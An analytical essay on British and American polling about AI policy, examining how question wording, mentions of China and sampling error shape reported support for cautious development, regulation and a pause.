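After finding majorities for ten policies, Dupont and colleagues wanted to know "how strong this support is in practice", so they asked British adults to choose between two approaches to AI. Thirty-nine per cent said the UK should try to stay at the technological frontier and develop AI rapidly, so that it had the most powerful systems in the world. Forty-three per cent said it should develop AI responsibly, even if this meant slowing down and letting "other countries like China" take the lead. The remaining 18 per cent did not know.

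The 4-point gap could easily be chance. The margin of error for the gap between two answers to the same question is nearly twice the margin for either answer, because a person who switches sides lowers one figure and raises the other. For shares p and q in a simple random sample of n people, it is

1.96 × √((p + q − (p − q)²) / n)

The margin of error here is about 4.0 points with 2,000 respondents and 5.6 with 1,010, the size of one of Public First's British polls that year. Britons were therefore about evenly divided on this question, although 68 per cent wanted companies to disclose details of their models and safety testing.

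The wording makes the result hard to interpret. Someone who wanted Britain both to develop AI responsibly and to stay at the frontier could not choose that answer. The word "responsibly" also makes caution more attractive, since hardly anyone favours irresponsible development, while the mention of China draws attention to its drawbacks. A single version of the question cannot show which effect was stronger.

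The downside was not very realistic either, because American companies had the most advanced models in 2024 and a British slowdown would not by itself have put China ahead of them.

Neither option mentions regulation, and a person can want Britain to have the world's most powerful AI and still want companies to label what it generates. If 76 per cent wanted compulsory labels now and 39 per cent chose the frontier option, at least 15 per cent of adults (76 + 39 − 100) wanted both. That is nearly four in ten of those who chose the frontier option, and the true overlap is probably much larger. The forced choice is therefore better evidence about the pace of development than about support for the ten policies.

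Dupont and colleagues also showed respondents arguments for each side, and people agreed with all of them about equally. Many probably saw some merit in both positions, in which case a news story about a Chinese breakthrough or an AI accident might have changed their answer.

When respondents explained their choice in their own words, those who preferred the frontier gave similar reasons, mostly about the economy, security and the danger of letting China get ahead. The other side's reasons were more varied. One 35-year-old woman wrote that "developing too fast means more mistakes", while a 55-year-old woman wrote that the country had more important issues at the moment, which is not a safety concern. The web version of the report also includes a comment that the United States needs to be the leader in AI. This comment is not in the PDF and may have been copied from the American survey by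 mistake.

Fifty-six per cent of Britons wanted lawmakers to move cautiously to avoid unintended consequences, and 76 per cent wanted compulsory labels now, so at least 32 per cent of adults held both views. They may have wanted Parliament to act soon but draft the law with care, so the two views don't necessarily contradict each other.

### American questions about falling behind

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates regulation, got a much more lopsided answer in July 2024. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 75 per cent preferred a careful, controlled approach to AI over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

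AIPI stated no downside to its careful option and described it as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A voter who worried about China could pick it without feeling that this helped China. AIPI has used similar descriptions since. In June 2026, it told respondents that government tests of AI models would look for help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks (AIPI, 2026).

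A Fox News poll in December 2025 had a similar design and result. Eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks to the country, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In Fox's question, China appeared only as a reason to go faster, whereas Public First made a Chinese lead part of the careful option.

| Poll | Careful option | Cost stated in that option | Chose it |
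|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, UK, 2024 | Develop AI responsibly | Slowing down and letting countries like China lead | 43% |
| AIPI, US, July 2024 | Take a careful, controlled approach | None | 75% in each party |
| Fox News, US, December 2025 | Take a careful approach to manage risks | None | About 80% |
| Change Research, US, April 2026 | Regulate AI more strictly | Possibly losing the lead to China | A majority |

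The Change Research poll is the main reason to doubt that mentioning China always divides people. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported that most of its 2,702 registered voters chose stricter regulation even when told that the United States might lose its lead. This warning was softer than Public First's because it presented the loss as a possibility, and the question was about regulation, which has generally been more popular than slowing down. But Change Research polled American voters two years later, so the difference in results may not be due to wording alone.

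Quinnipiac similarly found that 86 per cent supported safety standards even if they slowed AI down. Most Americans seem willing to accept slower development, at least for the sake of standards, but less willing to accept another country taking the lead.

People may understand "falling behind" differently depending on which country they think leads in AI. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that most Americans thought it at least somewhat important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. Yet 36 per cent of both chatbot users and non-users thought China was already more advanced, and far fewer thought the United States was. For people who believe China is ahead, "falling behind" is not a new consequence of regulation. Some of them may want to speed up for that reason, and others may think there is no lead left to protect.

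### The POLITICO Poll of September 2026

Public First put a similar trade-off to Americans in September 2026. The firm ran that month's POLITICO Poll, according to *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), an Anadolu news agency story in The Express Tribune. The poll surveyed 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September and had a reported margin of error of 2.2 points.

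In the poll, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes POLITICO's description of this group as people who saw a "real possibility" of it. The group is made up of 26 per cent who called the risk moderate, 20 per cent who called it significant and 17 per cent who thought the outcome almost certain. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none. Its title overstates the finding, because people who call a risk moderate are not necessarily terrified.

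Public First also asked whether AI was now "good enough", so that development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether companies should keep building more advanced systems for their benefits. The pause won by 17 points:

| Answer | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Pause development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
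| Continue development | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Neither of these two | 21% | 14% | 16% |

Goddard reports that Americans were split when Public First asked whether it was acceptable to slow down, and possibly fall behind other countries, to reduce the risk. Trump voters in particular prioritised keeping a lead over countries such as China. Yet the same sample favoured a pause when the alternative was more benefits from AI. This contrast is better evidence that the prospect of falling behind affects support than a comparison between countries or years would be, though the two questions differed in other ways too.

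The pause question is also the closest Public First has come to polling on the open letter's proposal, but it set no time limit and combined the pause with the claim that AI is already good enough. That claim may have put off people who want a pause because they find current AI unreliable. Even so, twice as many Americans chose the pause as had supported a research ban in the firm's 2023 poll, though people had seen more than three years of AI news between the two polls.

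Sixty-three per cent of adults saw at least a moderate risk and 48 per cent wanted a pause, so at least 15 per cent saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. They may have doubted that a pause would work, or feared that other countries would ignore it.

### Whether support lasts

News events just before the September poll may well have raised support for a pause. Landymore reports that an Anthropic researcher had just quit, accusing the company of gambling with people's lives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed the call. The New York Times covered Amodei's proposal on 12 September, the day before Public First began polling. About half of Americans thought that AI leaders who give such warnings sincerely believe them, while 26 per cent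 saw the warnings as marketing. A single poll cannot show how much of the support for a pause will remain once the news coverage fades.

Repeated polls are more useful here, but they can miss many changes of opinion. If 60 per cent of people support a regulator in two successive years, the supporters may be the same people both times, or a quarter of them may have changed their minds and been replaced by an equal number of others. A pollster would have to interview the same people twice to find out, and Public First's published reports compare separate samples.

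Those comparisons suggest that British concern lasted from 2023 to 2024. The share who said AI was developing faster than they had expected rose from 38 to 54 per cent. In 2023, 21 per cent put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years at 10 per cent or more. In 2024, 24 per cent put the chance that a superintelligence would do so above 10 per cent. But neither question is about policy, and Public First changed the answer options on its policy list between the two years.

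The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) cites a September 2024 YouGov poll in which 72 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, up 15 points in a year. By contrast, Public First's own American survey of 2025 found less enthusiasm for adopting policies immediately. One explanation is that people still wanted more rules in general but had become less sure about particular ones.

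### Whether it affects votes

Very few American voters treat AI as a leading issue. When Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters in June 2026 for the biggest issue facing the country, 1 per cent chose AI, and another 3 per cent named it as the second biggest. For the cost of living, first and second choices together came to 46 per cent.

Such questions somewhat understate the importance of AI, because a voter who fears losing a job to a chatbot might pick "jobs and the economy", which 23 per cent chose. But the answers suggest that a candidate who opposed a popular AI rule would lose few votes over that alone. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) also reports an AP-NORC poll which found that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI. Voters who want strict rules but trust neither party to write them may not know whom to reward, and so have little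 reason to switch.

### American party differences

Trump and Harris voters differ less on AI than on many other subjects. In September 2026 they were 10 points apart on whether AI poses at least a moderate risk to humanity and 14 points apart on a pause. If each group had about 600 people, both differences are probably real, because a gap of more than about 6 points is unlikely to be chance. Landymore reports that the two groups were equally likely to give the most alarmed answer, that it is almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity.

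Harris voters favoured a pause by 30 points. Trump voters were more divided, favouring it by 44 to 40 per cent. With 600 people, the margin of error on that lead would be about 7 points, so Trump voters may have been evenly split. The share who chose neither answer was higher among all adults than among Harris or Trump voters, so people who voted for neither candidate, or did not vote, must have been less decided than either group.

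President Trump has played down the danger of AI and made its development an economic priority, but in the POLITICO Poll of April 2026, only 13 per cent of his voters wanted the government to stay out of the industry. About three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles. These options are very different, and a company might welcome broad principles because they would require little of it. The combined figure therefore shows that most Trump voters accept some role for government, but not how strict they want it to be.

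YouGov's 2024 poll had similar results, with 83 per cent of Harris supporters and 66 per cent of Trump supporters in favour of more AI regulation. Of the 40 industries on YouGov's list, AI was the one Trump supporters most wanted to regulate more.

The size of the party gap depends partly on how a pollster describes caution about AI. AIPI presented it as protection against terrorists and foreign adversaries, and found no gap. When Public First presented it as a risk of falling behind other countries, Trump voters were especially reluctant. Many conservatives probably care about national security in both cases, and the wording determines whether that concern leads them to support or oppose going slowly.

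### Party and age in Britain

In Britain in 2023, Dupont and colleagues found majority support for an AI regulator in every group they tested, including each age band, the supporters of each party, and both sides of the Brexit vote. Support also held whether or not people had used ChatGPT, and whether or not they thought AI might cause human extinction. Even respondents with broadly libertarian views (economically right-wing and socially liberal) did not seem to disagree with the rest about who should decide what AI may do.

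Dupont and colleagues write that disagreement over the 2024 forced choice crossed demographic groups and political parties, so a Labour or Conservative leader who picked either side would have disappointed many of the party's own voters. One party's supporters could still have leaned somewhat further towards the frontier than another's.

Age made a clearer difference to how people used AI and what they expected from it. In 2023, 46 per cent of British adults under 35 had used ChatGPT, compared with 32 per cent of all adults. A year later, most under-35s said they would at least try an AI tutor or personal assistant. Young adults also thought it more likely that AI could do their job as well as them within 20 years. On a scale from 0 to 10, 18- to 24-year-olds rated the likelihood at 5.22 on average, and people aged 65 and over rated it at 2.99. Most of the older group had probably retired,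 so the question was hypothetical for many of them.

This does not show that young people want fewer rules. A student who uses a chatbot every day may like it and still worry about finding work. In the Fox News poll, American voters under 30 were more likely than average to want a slower pace, while those aged 65 and over were more likely to support forging ahead. Older Britons were not wary of every use of AI in 2023 either. When Dupont and colleagues asked what society should use AI for, people over 65 were almost twice as likely as those under 25 to choose detecting welfare fraud.
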